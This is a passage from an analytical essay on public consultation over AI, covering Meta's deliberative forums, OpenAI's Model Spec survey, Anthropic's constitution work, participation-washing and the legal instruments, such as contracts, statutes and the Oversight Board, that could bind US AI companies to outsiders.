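In November 2025, Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft jointly sponsored the next forum, in which 503 people in India and the United States discussed AI agents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among the sponsors. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that academics and campaign groups vetted the briefing, and that some of them served on the expert panels.

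Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks. They were wary of using them for medicine and money, but less so if a person had to approve the final action. They also wanted agents to ask users about their cultural norms rather than guess from their location or language. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* calls the event a possible blueprint for further collaboration, but does not say what Meta will do differently.

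Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, said that the views expressed "underscore the importance of our key focus areas". She was describing public agreement with the company's existing priorities rather than public influence on them. Unlike a private forum, a shared one prevents any single sponsor from burying an unwelcome result, but it also lets each of the six companies wait for the others to make the first costly change.

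In the same month, Meta held a forum on wearable devices with 550 people, again in India and the United States. According to Meta, one of the guiding questions was who should decide the rules for this technology. This is the closest Meta has come to asking about power in any of its forums, though the subject was devices such as camera glasses, not AI models. Both 2025 forums covered two countries, compared with 32 in 2022. Alice Siu of the Stanford lab said that more companies would join another forum on agents in 2026.

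### OpenAI's grants and survey

OpenAI began in 2023 by giving ten teams $100,000 each to experiment with what it called democratic inputs to AI. It said from the start that the results would not be binding. The recipients included Rappler, a news site in the Philippines, and vTaiwan, a Taiwanese group that runs online consultations. OpenAI later reported that the teams had struggled to recruit people across the digital divide and to turn a wide range of views into one coherent result. In January 2024, according to Silicon Republic, OpenAI announced a Collective Alignment team that would gather public opinion on how models should behave and put suggestions into practice.

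The team's main test concerned the Model Spec, OpenAI's published document on how its models should behave. After pilot studies that also involved about 1,000 people, the team surveyed roughly 1,000 people in 19 countries. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about a third lived in the United States and that others lived in countries including Mexico, India, South Africa, Japan and Kenya. Participants had to read English but could explain their answers in their own language.

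OpenAI chose prompts on sensitive subjects and generated four replies to each. Participants ranked the replies for 5 to 20 prompts and gave their reasons, without reading the Model Spec or talking to anyone. They could also write their own criteria for a good reply, but OpenAI explained in a later post that nobody else saw these. If a nurse had written that a reply about drug doses should name the units used in Kenyan clinics, no other participant could have supported her suggestion.

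OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same replies as the Model Spec seemed to require. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time, and OpenAI concluded that the public largely agreed with the Spec. But if this figure counts pairs of replies placed in the same order, as seems likely, a random ranking would score 50%. OpenAI also acknowledges that the model had been trained on human preference data, which probably affected how it interpreted the Spec. The 80% therefore partly measures agreement with a model that had already learned what people tend to like.

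Where people's views differed from the Spec, OpenAI adopted some changes, deferred some and rejected others. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the results, gives an example of each.

- Adopted: the Spec already allowed general persuasive political content. The new wording makes clear that this covers anything written for a broad audience, whatever the topic and whichever politician or party it concerns.
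- Deferred: many participants wanted the models to write erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI said this matched its existing intentions, but that it needed more research and product work on safeguards.
- Rejected: many participants wanted political content tailored to particular audiences. OpenAI refused because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale.

The kind of proposals OpenAI adopted matters more than the number. OpenAI distinguishes clarifications, which the Spec's principles already supported, from changes of principle, which they did not. The adopted example is a clarification, and the deferred one matches what OpenAI already meant to do. Only the proposal on tailored political content would have required OpenAI to change its position, and OpenAI declined it. Judging by these three examples, the survey improved the Spec's wording but had little influence on its substance.

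OpenAI deserves credit for explaining its refusals and publishing the data, which lets others check its conclusions. It also listed the survey's faults at length, including that it never showed participants the final proposals to check whether it had understood their views. But it said in advance that public input was less likely to change more fundamental rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the normal procedure, in which anyone at the company can propose a change and a group of staff from across the company approves it. Public feedback is one of several things they consider.

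### Anthropic's Americans, interviews and constitution

Anthropic's best-known consultation included only American adults. Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI* describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, gathered 1,000 people in 2023 to draft a constitution for AI containing "the public's principles". Participants voted online on short statements about how a model should behave and could add their own, which gave them more control over the agenda than OpenAI's participants had, but they did not discuss the statements with one another.

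Ovadya and colleagues noted that Anthropic trained a research model on the result and later used one clause, on respect for disability rights, in a model that it released. The change was small but traceable, and it applied in every country where the model was available. If the nurse in Nairobi disliked the clause, or wanted to add one about poor countries, she had no way to say so.

In late 2025, a version of Anthropic's model Claude interviewed about 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries about their hopes and fears about AI. This allowed large numbers of outsiders to take part, and they could raise concerns that a questionnaire would omit. But the interviews were not tied to any particular decision, and participants did not hear one another's views. The sample's size also does not make it representative, because everyone who answered had already chosen to use Claude and was willing to be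 interviewed by it. Probably few of them distrusted AI.

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which replaced its earlier list of principles with a long explanation of how the model should behave and why. Staff wrote it with comments from outside experts and earlier Claude models, not through a public exercise like the one in 2023. The 81,000 interviews are an unlikely source for it, since Anthropic published its account of them two months later.

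There is a reasonable case for having a few people draft a constitution like Anthropic's, because it has to be coherent and a thousand people voting on separate statements tend to produce a list. But that does not explain why nobody outside the company's circle of experts could object to a draft. Anthropic could have shown one to panels in Kenya, South Korea and a dozen other countries, and published its reasons for rejecting any of their objections.

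### The Global Dialogues

The Collective Intelligence Project also runs its own regular survey, the Global Dialogues, which took place every other month in 2025. The project's *How the World Lives with AI* reports seven rounds with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. Participants answer questions online and can also propose ideas and vote on one another's. If the nurse complained here about drug doses in Swahili, other participants could at least vote to agree with her.

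The sample is less global than it looks from the list of countries. The ninth round had 1,103 participants in 69 countries, an average of about 16 per country, and 67% were under 35. The Collective Intelligence Project recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and acknowledges that the result is not a nationally representative poll.

About 55% of people trusted chatbots, but only 34% trusted the companies that make them. The 2025 index report says that 58% trusted chatbots more than their elected representatives, and that 37% thought AI could make better decisions than those representatives. *Democracy and AI*, the Collective Intelligence Project's annual review, instead gives 58% as the share who thought AI could make better decisions. The 37% and 58% figures may come from different rounds, but a mix-up seems more likely, since the share was also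 about 37% in the ninth round.

The same review says that Meta, Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry and the British and American AI safety institutes used the findings "to stress-test assumptions and shape evaluation agendas". It does not name a decision that the findings changed. The Dialogues are faster than the assemblies were. Because the survey already runs every other month, it could have asked people in 70 countries about the June order while the Koreans were still locked out. The results would not have restored the Koreans' access, but they would have made it harder for the Commerce Department to assume that nobody abroad cared.

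### Users and other affected people

Companies mostly consult people who use their products or might use them. The 2022 forum sampled social media users, the 2023 forum took place in countries with many Meta users, and Anthropic interviewed people who already used Claude. This makes sense for improving a product, but the all-affected principle covers everyone whose important interests are at stake, including many people who never use a chatbot. A patient in Nairobi depends on the dose that a nurse looks up with AI. A customer of a Korean bank depends on whether the bank's engineers can find security holes in their own systems, and a family in a war zone may depend on software it has never heard of.

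Users and other affected people can want opposite things. Many of OpenAI's participants wanted help with tailored political messages, which would be useful to someone running a campaign in Kenya. The voters who received the messages might not want them, and most of those voters would have had no part in the survey. OpenAI protected them by refusing what its participants asked for. It was probably right to refuse, since participants had judged single replies and had not considered what would happen if thousands of campaigns sent such messages at once. But the company was acting as a trustee for voters who could neither authorise it nor remove it.

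Sampling the general public, as Meta did in 2023 and 2024, is a partial solution. It can bring in people who do not use AI, if they accept the invitation. But a random sample of 300 Nigerians would include few people harmed by any particular decision. A company that wanted to hear from those people would have to look for them, for example by asking clinics for the names of patients and staff harmed by a chatbot's mistake.

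### How a chatbot behaves, and whether to release it

These exercises dealt almost entirely with how models behave, the first of the four kinds of decision that affect outsiders. The 2023 proposals fell under 12 headings, ranging from whether chatbots should reveal that they are bots to whether they should discuss offensive topics. None covered whether Meta should release a model, which tests it should pass first, or who should have access to it. OpenAI's participants compared replies from existing models. No company asked people abroad about military use or how to share the profits.

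A chatbot's behaviour can affect a patient's life, for example through whether it answers a nurse's question about a dose and whether it admits to being unsure. One of the 2023 proposals also directly concerned the position of outsiders. It said that chatbots should draw their perspectives from the country where they were created, which for Meta is the United States. After discussion, 77% of Brazilian participants agreed, compared with 58% of Americans. But most participants in all four countries also wanted chatbots to cite users' local media and national organisations, even when this went against the values of the chatbot's maker. Participants considered 38 proposals in one weekend, which left little time to work out what they meant by supporting both.

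Companies could reply that the public knows what it is like to use a chatbot but cannot judge whether an unreleased model is safe, especially when the test results are secret. That is a fair reason not to let a panel decide on a release, but a weaker reason never to ask the public about one. People without technical knowledge could still say which kinds of organisation should get a tool like Mythos 5 first, or how much notice a company owes a hospital before withdrawing a model. Large consultations are also feasible, since Meta consulted 6,300 people in 32 countries over a weekend about bullying in virtual reality.

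A more awkward limit is that companies control only part of a US AI project. Suppose Anthropic had asked its 81,000 users in 2025 whether it should cut off foreign customers without notice, and nearly all had said no. It would still have had to obey the Commerce Department in June. The survey might have helped it argue with the department beforehand, but no federal agency took part in any of these consultations as the body required to respond to the results.

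### The five questions applied

All of these exercises seem to belong at L1 on the Democracy Levels, where the public only advises. Meta has gone further with its Oversight Board, which can overrule it on individual posts, but it has given its forums no such power. The table applies the five questions to each exercise.

| Exercise | Who set the question? | Was the decision still open? | Must the decider answer? | Can participants delay or overrule it? | Who can end the exercise? |
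|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2022 | Meta, with Stanford | Yes for safety rules, no for building the metaverse | No, but Meta names one result | No | Meta |
| Meta, 2023 | Meta, with Stanford | Yes for chatbot behaviour, no for launching chatbots | No, but Meta lists some effects | No | Meta |
| Meta, 2024 | Meta, with Stanford | Probably, for the features of agents | No, and Meta names no change | No | Meta |
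| Six companies, 2025 | The companies, with Stanford | Probably, for safeguards on agents | No | No | The companies, each of which can leave |
| OpenAI, 2025 | OpenAI, which chose the prompts | Yes for detailed rules, hardly for basic ones | No, but OpenAI gave reasons for its main refusals | No | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Anthropic and its partner, though participants added statements | Yes, for a research model | No | No | Anthropic |
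| Anthropic interviews, 2025 | Anthropic | No particular decision | No | No | Anthropic |
| Global Dialogues | The Collective Intelligence Project, sometimes with companies | No particular decision | No | No | The organisation or its funders |

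## Whether consultation can leave outsiders worse off

Nobody who took part in the company consultations could delay or overrule a decision. Critics think a consultation without that power can do more damage than wasting participants' time, which would give outsiders a reason to decline some invitations.

1. The people consulted have no power over the decision.
2. The decider cites the consultation as a sign that the decision is legitimate.
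3. This reassures people who would otherwise have pressed the decider to share power, so they press less hard.
4. So outsiders end up worse off than if nobody had consulted them.

Suppose Kenya's health ministry is drafting a rule that AI companies must give clinics 90 days' notice before withdrawing a model. An American company then holds a weekend forum with 300 Kenyans and announces that it has listened to them. The ministry, which has plenty of other work, takes this as a reason to drop the rule. A nurse in Nairobi who did not attend the forum is now worse off, because the company can withdraw the model her clinic uses without giving 90 days' notice.

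The three premises aren't enough to establish the conclusion, because losing pressure does no harm if the pressure would have failed anyway, and the forum might win something by itself. Suppose the ministry had a 10% chance of getting the notice period and the forum cuts this to 6%. If the forum has a separate 2% chance of persuading the company, the total chance falls to about 8% and the nurse is worse off. If the forum's chance is 5%, the total rises to nearly 11%. She breaks even if the forum's chance is a little over 4%.

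If the ministry's chance was only 1% to begin with and the forum cuts it to 0.6%, the forum needs only a 0.4% chance of its own to make up the loss. Using the forum as cover is therefore a greater threat to South Korea, which has chips to bargain with, than to Kenya.

### Participation-washing

Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, call the danger "participation-washing" and trace it to older fields such as development, where agencies used participation to overcome local resistance to their schemes. Sloane and her co-authors distinguish three forms of participation in machine learning.

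- Participation as work. People improve AI systems without pay and often without knowing it, for instance by sorting photographs to prove that they are not robots.
- Participation as consultation. Designers hold a workshop or two and leave. Where cities require workshops before they grant a permit, the event can become a performance that the experts ignore.
- Participation as justice. Designers and communities work together for years and both benefit. Sloane and colleagues doubt that companies can do this well.

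The first form involves a harm that the four-step argument leaves out. If the nurse spends three evenings correcting a chatbot's Swahili without pay, and the company sells the improved version to her clinic, the clinic pays for work she did for free. Abeba Birhane and colleagues, in *Power to the People?* (2022), describe a precedent from the 1970s and 1980s, when large American corporations involved office workers in designing office technology. The products improved, but the process did not have to benefit the workers and was very unlikely to give them any power. Sloane and colleagues want companies to ask for consent, let people refuse, and pay those who agree. This would address the unpaid work but not the use of consultation as cover.

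### Three American cities

The most detailed recent evidence on consultation that gives participants no power comes from inside the United States. Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, analysed 22 documents about public-sector technology in Allegheny County, Detroit and Oakland. They argue that agencies record participation in forms that suit them, such as attendance, meeting counts and coded comments. A demand not to use the system at all fits none of these forms, so it is left out, and the file shows only that a consultation took place.

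Allegheny County, in Pennsylvania, uses an algorithm to score the risk that a child is being mistreated. The county called community engagement a priority and counted six meetings. The stakeholders named in its evaluation were agency staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a judge. Families scored by the algorithm do not appear as participants in any of the documents. A company could likewise invite software founders from Nairobi and report that it had consulted Kenya.

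Detroit police signed a facial recognition contract in 2017 without asking the public. When the council debated the contract in September 2020, the campaigner Tawana Petty objected that the city was using racially biased technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. A councilman replied that victims of crime wanted every available tool, and the contract went ahead. Petty had questioned whether the system should exist at all, but the council treated her objection as one preference to weigh against others.

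Oakland did better by letting its council approve surveillance technology only after considering the advice of a Privacy Advisory Commission and finding that the benefits outweigh the costs. This duty is stricter than the compulsory workshops Sloane and colleagues discussed, because a permit rule can be satisfied by holding an event, whereas Oakland's councillors must weigh specific advice and reach a finding that somebody can challenge. Even so, the commission's nine volunteers had no full-time staff, and a lawsuit accused the police and the city attorney of withholding documents the commissioners had requested.

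These cases support the first premise, but they do not show that consultation made anyone worse off. Pandey and Saxena chose them to illustrate different sides of their theory, and it is impossible to tell from documents what residents would have won without hearings. Detroit counts against the third premise. The campaigners kept going after they lost, and in 2021 the council passed an ordinance requiring a hearing and a vote before the police acquire new surveillance technology. The ordinance has a large loophole for "exigent circumstances", which the police define, but the campaigners still ended up with more than they had before the council ignored them.

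The consultation wore the campaigners down. Petty described herself as "beyond exhausted", and a campaign can run out of volunteers even if the consultation misled nobody. Foreign campaigners would probably tire sooner, since they can't threaten to vote anyone off the council.

### Do powerless bodies get ignored, and do deciders boast about them?

A body without formal power can still persuade governments. *Can the use of minipublics backfire?* (Van Dijk and Lefevere, 2022) cites an OECD review of 55 mini-publics in which about four in ten had all their recommendations carried out, five in ten had some, and one in ten had none. These figures include measures that governments already intended to take, so they may overstate the mini-publics' influence. Most of those governments also had to face the same public at the next election, and they will probably adopt fewer recommendations from outsiders,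 who cannot vote.

The second premise was doubtful a few years ago. *Going public* (2023), a study of participation in commercial AI labs, found that labs had no incentive to disclose their use of it, and a company gets no cover from a consultation it doesn't publicize. Companies have since become much more eager to publish their consultations, and Meta's use of its 2024 forum to introduce a vision of superintelligence came close to cover.

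But a company can claim to be democratic without consulting anyone. New Global Politics' *Democratizing AI* points out that technology firms use the phrase to mean giving more people access to AI or spreading its benefits, neither of which requires a collective decision. Companies could still make this claim if outsiders boycotted every consultation, so a consultation harms outsiders only through the extra reassurance it provides.

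### How people judge a decision after a mini-public

Survey experiments partly test the third premise. Van Dijk and Lefevere asked 3,102 adults in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, to read invented newspaper articles about €10 million of extra transport spending. In some versions, a mini-public of 50 citizens chosen by lot recommended two measures, and the government adopted both, one or neither. In others, the government decided without a mini-public.

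Germann, Marien and Muradova (*Scaling Up?*, 2022) ran a similar experiment with 1,309 Irish citizens, on whether to introduce a basic income. People who get the outcome they want tend to think any process fair, so every participant read that the final decision had gone against their view. Some read that a mini-public had agreed with them and been overruled, and others that it had disagreed with them and been followed.

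The table converts the results to a scale of 0 to 100. Each figure is the difference from a decision made without a mini-public.

| | Flanders: process was fair | Flanders: would accept decision | Ireland: process was fair | Ireland: would accept decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice followed | +10.7 | +7.5 | +9.6 | +5.8 |
| Advice rejected | −10.7 | −8.8 | +4.5 | +1.4 (could be chance) |

In Ireland, having a mini-public raised perceived fairness by 7 points on average, regardless of what happened to its advice. In Flanders, the effect depended on the government's response, and people were less satisfied when the government rejected the advice than when there was no mini-public. Even when the government adopted one of the two measures, ratings were about 3 to 5 points lower than with no mini-public, though Van Dijk and Lefevere had not predicted this result and treat it cautiously.

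The Irish figure of +4.5 is less direct evidence of cover than it seems. People did think a process fairer because of a body that changed nothing, but the figure combines two situations. In half the cases, the whole electorate overruled the mini-public in a referendum, so the public still made the decision. In the other half, parliament overruled it, which is closer to what a company or a department would do. The gain there was about 3 points and could have been chance.

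The two countries may differ for several reasons. The Irish have seen real assemblies succeed and fail, so one rejection may not shock them. The Flemish government in the story had also set up the panel itself and then chosen two other measures. Van Dijk and Lefevere cite an older experiment in which one player divided $20 and always kept $17. People thought him less fair if they had been allowed to speak first.

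Van Dijk and Lefevere say the Flemish mini-public backfired. It did for the government, but the result might be good news for outsiders, because an angry public could put more pressure on the decider. In that case, the reverse of the third premise would be true. However, the experiments measured only opinions, and nobody followed up to see whether participants complained to anyone.

All the participants also learned what the mini-public had recommended and what happened next, whereas a company's audience often learns neither. If a press release mentions the forum but leaves out the recommendations the company refused, readers may assume that the company followed the advice, and the top row of the table would then be the better guide to their reaction. This is a guess, because neither experiment included a group that heard about the mini-public but not about what happened to its recommendations.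 Testing it would be useful and inexpensive.

Both experiments asked participants, who lived in Flanders or were Irish citizens, to judge panels of their own compatriots. No experiment of this kind seems to have asked Kenyans whether an American decision is fairer because some Kenyans discussed it, or asked Americans whether they think better of their government for consulting Kenyans.

Two other findings suggest that cover might work poorly across borders. *Mini publics lack of representativeness and legitimacy beliefs*, an experiment with 1,308 people, found that even slight bias in a panel's membership substantially reduced the gain in legitimacy, and that larger bias could erase it. To many Americans, a panel with four American members in 100 would probably look very biased. *Perceptions of a global democratic deficit*, an international survey experiment, found that neither common ways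 of framing the issue nor better knowledge changed how democratic people thought world politics was, so a company's announcement may not change their view much either.

### Himmelreich's case against democratising AI

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich would object to many consultations even if they had real power. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes the demand that more people take part in more decisions about AI, and raises five objections. Wider participation:

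1. rests on weak grounds, because AI does not create a need for democratic legitimation;
2. duplicates existing institutions;
3. uses up resources, which leads to injustices;
4. is morally short-sighted, since the public has blind spots of its own;
5. is the wrong remedy for the injustices that prompt the demand.

Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024), in *Beyond Participatory AI*, set out the first objection in more detail. The objection is that participation takes substantial resources, so it needs a justification, such as coercion, pervasive effects on people's lives, or a shared system of cooperation. Himmelreich argues that AI adds none of these, since courts, for example, were already coercing people before they used algorithms. Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that people in modern societies can no longer opt out of AI in medicine, finance or the courts, and that this is coercion in a broader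 sense. They accept that participation is demanding, and they want representative groups with real power, including the power to refuse a system, rather than everyone involved in everything.

Himmelreich seems right that the June order was an old kind of coercion, because it was the Commerce Department that denied people access to the model. But his second objection fails for outsiders, because existing institutions leave them out. His remedy, making the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic, has the same gap, since a Commerce Department fully accountable to Americans could still have cut off Korea.

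His third objection is harder to dismiss. Even if nobody is deceived, outsiders can lose when consultation uses money that could have helped them in another way. The 2021 Global Assembly cost about $1 million. That would pay ten technical staff at a Kenyan regulator $50,000 a year each for two years, and they could test chatbots in Swahili. But funders might never have offered the money for that purpose, in which case the assembly took nothing from the nurse.

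One can strongly criticise participation without accepting Himmelreich's position. Srijan Pandey, who wrote the study of the three cities with Saxena, also co-wrote a reply to the sceptics, *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues, 2025). It describes eight common arguments against democratising AI as plausible but mistaken.

### What a powerless consultation can still do

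One reply to the argument about cover is that decision-makers often don't know the effects of their decisions. In Allegheny County, according to research that Pandey and Saxena cite, the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% disparity between Black and white children in the share of cases sent for investigation. Staff, who knew things the score left out, reduced it to 9% by looking at each family's situation and allowing for the model's limits. The nurse likewise knows which doses a chatbot gets wrong, so a company that wants a reliable product has good reason to listen to her.

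The reply holds only if the decider wants what outsiders want. When their interests conflict, outsiders can be worse off for having answered honestly. Suppose the Commerce Department had asked the Korean organisations how long they could manage without Mythos 5, and they had truthfully answered three weeks. An official worried about their safety would have limited any suspension to three weeks, but one looking for leverage would have learned how long he could safely withhold access.

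A consultation can also give critics a text to quote. Oakland adopted privacy principles that included a community group's statement that accountability means more than being "a passive receptacle for feedback". The plaintiffs in the lawsuit over the missing documents could also cite an ordinance. If a company published a list of what 300 Kenyans asked for, with its answers, a reporter in Nairobi could check a year later what it had done. Someone must have the time and money to use the list, and it has to be public, because otherwise reporters would have only the company's press release.

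### Can an advisory body grow into power?

The most hopeful reply is that advisory bodies sometimes become powerful, so outsiders should accept an advisory role now and try to strengthen it later. The European Parliament is the best example. It began in 1952 as an assembly of 78 national legislators who oversaw a common market in coal and steel. From 1958 governments had to consult it on many European laws but could ignore its opinion. It gained powers over the budget in the 1970s, was first directly elected in 1979, and gained a veto over some laws in 1993. Since 2009 most European laws have needed its consent.

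The treaty that made governments consult the Parliament also created the Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, trade unions and other groups. Governments had to consult the committee on many laws. Nearly seventy years later, it can also issue opinions on subjects it chooses, but it still can't block anything.

The clearest difference between the Parliament and the committee is the power to delay. In 1979 governments adopted a law setting production quotas for isoglucose, a sweetener made from starch, before the Parliament had given its opinion. Two starch companies sued, the Parliament joined the case, and in 1980 the European Court of Justice annulled the law. After that, the Parliament could bargain by threatening to hold back an opinion. The committee could not, because the treaty let governments set a deadline for its opinion, originally as short as ten days, and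 go ahead without one if the committee was late.

The Parliament had other advantages. From the start it could dismiss the executive by a two-thirds vote. Its members were politicians with careers to build, and after 1979 they could say that voters had elected them. When the Community began to collect its own revenue in 1970, national parliaments lost some control over the money, and several governments agreed that the Parliament should gain it. The committee's members came from organisations that could already lobby ministers directly, so they had less reason to fight for the committee. A single comparison cannot show which of these differences mattered most.

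A company forum has none of these advantages. It cannot delay a product launch by withholding its opinion or dismiss a director, and its members disperse after a weekend. Even the Parliament took 41 years to get its first veto over legislation. Each new treaty needed the agreement of governments whose own voters would gain representation, whereas Americans who strengthened a panel of Kenyans and Koreans would be giving power to voters in other countries. A body for outsiders could still gain power, but probably only if foreign governments bargained for it or if the body could delay decisions from the beginning.

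### When the argument holds

Consultation is most likely to harm the analyst in Seoul if it takes place during a negotiation. Suppose that in late June, while Korea was pressing for access to Mythos 5, the Commerce Department had invited 200 foreign users to a forum on "responsible access" and promised a summary in the autumn. Korea had bargaining power, but its ministers might have agreed to wait for the summary. The forum could not have changed the order, and if the department wrote the summary itself, nobody outside would have known what the users asked for. In that case, the argument that consultation can leave outsiders worse off is sound.

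The argument that a forum harms outsiders by reducing pressure on the company fails for the nurse if no ministry, newspaper or large customer is pressing the company on her behalf. She could still lose time or give away information that someone uses against her, but a paid afternoon describing wrong doses is likely to do her more good than harm. The argument also fails if the company must publish every request and refusal, because people who know that a company rejected advice give the company little credit and may hold the rejection against it.

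Korea could reduce the risk by accepting such an invitation while continuing to negotiate, and by insisting that participants publish their own account of what they asked for. If the department refused those terms, Korea would have good reason to stay away.

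## What could bind a US AI project

If the Commerce Department accepted Korea's terms for a forum and promised to answer every request in public, a new secretary could drop the promise a week later. Outsiders gain power over a US AI project only when someone can make the government or the company keep its promises. That depends on who can cancel a promise, how long cancelling takes, and who can sue over a breach.

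### Six kinds of promise

The table runs roughly from the weakest instrument to the strongest.

| Instrument | Who can revoke it | How fast | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company policy | Managers | The same day | Usually nobody, though regulators can punish deceptive claims |
| Charter or trust | Whoever its documents name, often directors and shareholders | Weeks or months | Trustees, shareholders, sometimes a state attorney general |
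| Contract | Either party, on the agreed terms | The notice period, often 30 to 90 days | The other party |
| Executive order | The president | The same day | Usually nobody outside the government |
| Statute | Congress and the president, or two-thirds of both chambers alone | Months or years | People whom the statute allows to sue |
| Treaty | In practice, often the president alone | The notice period, often six months or a year | Other governments, and American courts only in some cases |

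A company's own policy can be a weak constraint, because the company can drop it. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against its work on a Pentagon drone project, Google published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. It removed that pledge in February 2025, and nobody abroad had any right to stop it.

A charter or trust slows a company down by giving other people a say in its decisions. In 2023 Anthropic described a trust whose members would have no financial stake in the company and would choose a growing share of its directors, but said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. Neither the trustees nor the shareholders have to consult people in other countries.

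A contract can give outsiders the right to sue. Kenya's health ministry could refuse to buy a chatbot unless the company promised 90 days' notice before withdrawing it. The contract could name the clinics as beneficiaries, so that they could sue even if the ministry did not. But courts generally excuse a company for breaking a contract when its own government forbids it to perform, so Anthropic would still have had to switch off Mythos 5 in June. A careful ministry would ask for a payment that the company would owe even in that case, which would also give the company a reason to argue with the US government.

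An executive order binds federal agencies, but any president can revoke it. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. Most executive orders also state that they give nobody a right to sue.

Congress can create rights that survive a change of president, but a president can decline to enforce them. The law that forced the sale of TikTok's American business took effect on 19 January 2025. The next day the new president told the Justice Department not to enforce it for 75 days, and he kept extending the pause for the rest of the year. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress also cannot count on being able to stop a president from firing the head of an agency it creates.

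Leaving a treaty is often easier than repealing a statute, even though a treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate and binds the country to other governments. In 2020 the United States left the Open Skies treaty, which lets members fly over one another's territory to observe military forces. It gave six months' notice, and Congress did not vote on the withdrawal.

American courts enforce a treaty only if its terms or a statute make it part of domestic law. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had failed to tell 51 Mexican prisoners of their right to contact their consulate, and ordered it to review their cases. President Bush told state courts to comply. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that neither the ruling nor the president's instruction bound Texas, which executed one of the men, José Medellín, that August.

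The safest promise would therefore combine a statute that lets people abroad sue, a treaty that lets their governments complain if Congress repeals the statute, and a contract that makes the company pay.

### How Meta bound itself

Meta's Oversight Board is the best-known case of a technology company giving an outside body power over its decisions. Anyone with an active Facebook or Instagram account can ask the board for a review after losing an appeal to Meta. Under its charter, each standard panel includes a member from the region concerned (Oversight Board, 2023). If Facebook removed a post about drug doses by the nurse in Nairobi and rejected her appeal, she could ask the board to review the decision. No AI company offers her a similar review when its chatbot gets a dose wrong. However, the board chooses its cases and takes very few.

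The Oversight Board (2025) gives the details in its bylaws.

- Rulings on individual posts bind Meta, which has seven days to carry them out unless doing so could break the law. Meta must also look for identical posts, but it decides whether it has the capacity to act on them.
- Recommendations about Meta's rules are advisory, as are the policy opinions that Meta requests. Meta must reply in public within 60 days and may refuse.
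- WhatsApp, Messenger, private Instagram messages and virtual reality lie outside the board's reach unless Meta decides otherwise.

The Oversight Board can overrule Meta on a single AI-made video, but it can only make requests about Meta's rules. According to the board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*, it overturned Meta's decision to leave up a deepfake of a British local politician that contained hate speech against refugees. Bell (2026) reports in *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'* that the board also found fault with the rules behind such decisions, but there it could only ask Meta to give AI content priority when users report it.

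Advice has still had some effect. Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by December 2025, according to *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026). MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* puts the share that Meta has implemented at about 75%, which may include changes Meta would have made anyway. In January 2025 Meta ended fact-checking in the United States and loosened its rules on subjects such as immigration. The board sharply criticized Meta that April, when the new rules were already in force.

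Amending the Oversight Board's charter requires a majority of the trustees, a majority of the board and Meta's agreement. Meta therefore cannot weaken the charter alone, but it can block any expansion of it. Board members would like to advise AI companies, but Tolomia (2026), in *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running*, reports that this would require changes to the board's legal documents and that Meta has not moved forward with it.

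The Oversight Board's weak point is its funding, because Meta can end the board without breaching the charter by letting the money run out. Meta cannot take back what it has paid into the board's irrevocable trust, but it decides how much to give next. It has paid more than $280 million since the board began, and the board has issued just over 200 binding rulings in about five years, or roughly $1.4 million a ruling, although the money also paid for the recommendations. According to Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board*, Meta cut its funding significantly in 2026, signalled further cuts for the next two years, and told members that it might stop after 2028. A top-up announced in May 2026 keeps the board running until then.

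An AI company that copied this arrangement could fix the funding problem by paying a full endowment at the start, but it could not remove the exception for rulings that would break the law. If such a board had ordered Anthropic in June to restore the Korean agency's access to Mythos 5, the Commerce Department's order would have prevailed.

### Comments from abroad on federal rules

People outside the United States already have one formal way to address its agencies. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency must normally publish a draft of a planned regulation, then invite and consider comments from "interested persons". Commenters need not be citizens or residents. If the Food and Drug Administration proposed a rule on software that recommends drug doses, the nurse in Nairobi could submit her list of errors online for free.

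A comment carries more legal weight than anything said in a company forum, because a court can strike down a regulation if the agency failed to respond to a significant objection. The nurse probably could not bring the case herself, but an American hospital group harmed by the rule could usually rely on an objection she had raised.

The act makes an exception for any "military or foreign affairs function of the United States", which covers many of the decisions that matter most to outsiders. Some courts have read the exception narrowly and required the agency to show that asking for comments would have clearly undesirable international consequences. In March 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio interpreted it broadly, determining that all federal efforts to control the movement of people, goods, data and technology across the border are a foreign affairs function. Courts do not have to accept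 his determination, but agencies can cite it when they skip the comment period.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 separately exempts the Commerce Department's export controls from the duty to invite comments and from most court review. The June order probably rested on that act, because the order restricted foreigners' access to a technology. In any case, an instruction to a single company may not count as a regulation.

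The department sometimes asks for comments anyway. In January 2025 it issued a rule limiting exports of advanced chips and the most powerful models to most of the world, and gave the public 120 days to respond. Two days before the deadline, under a new president, it announced that it would rescind the rule. Foreign governments and Nvidia had both objected, and nobody outside the department can tell whose objections influenced the decision.

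### Five options and a citizens' track

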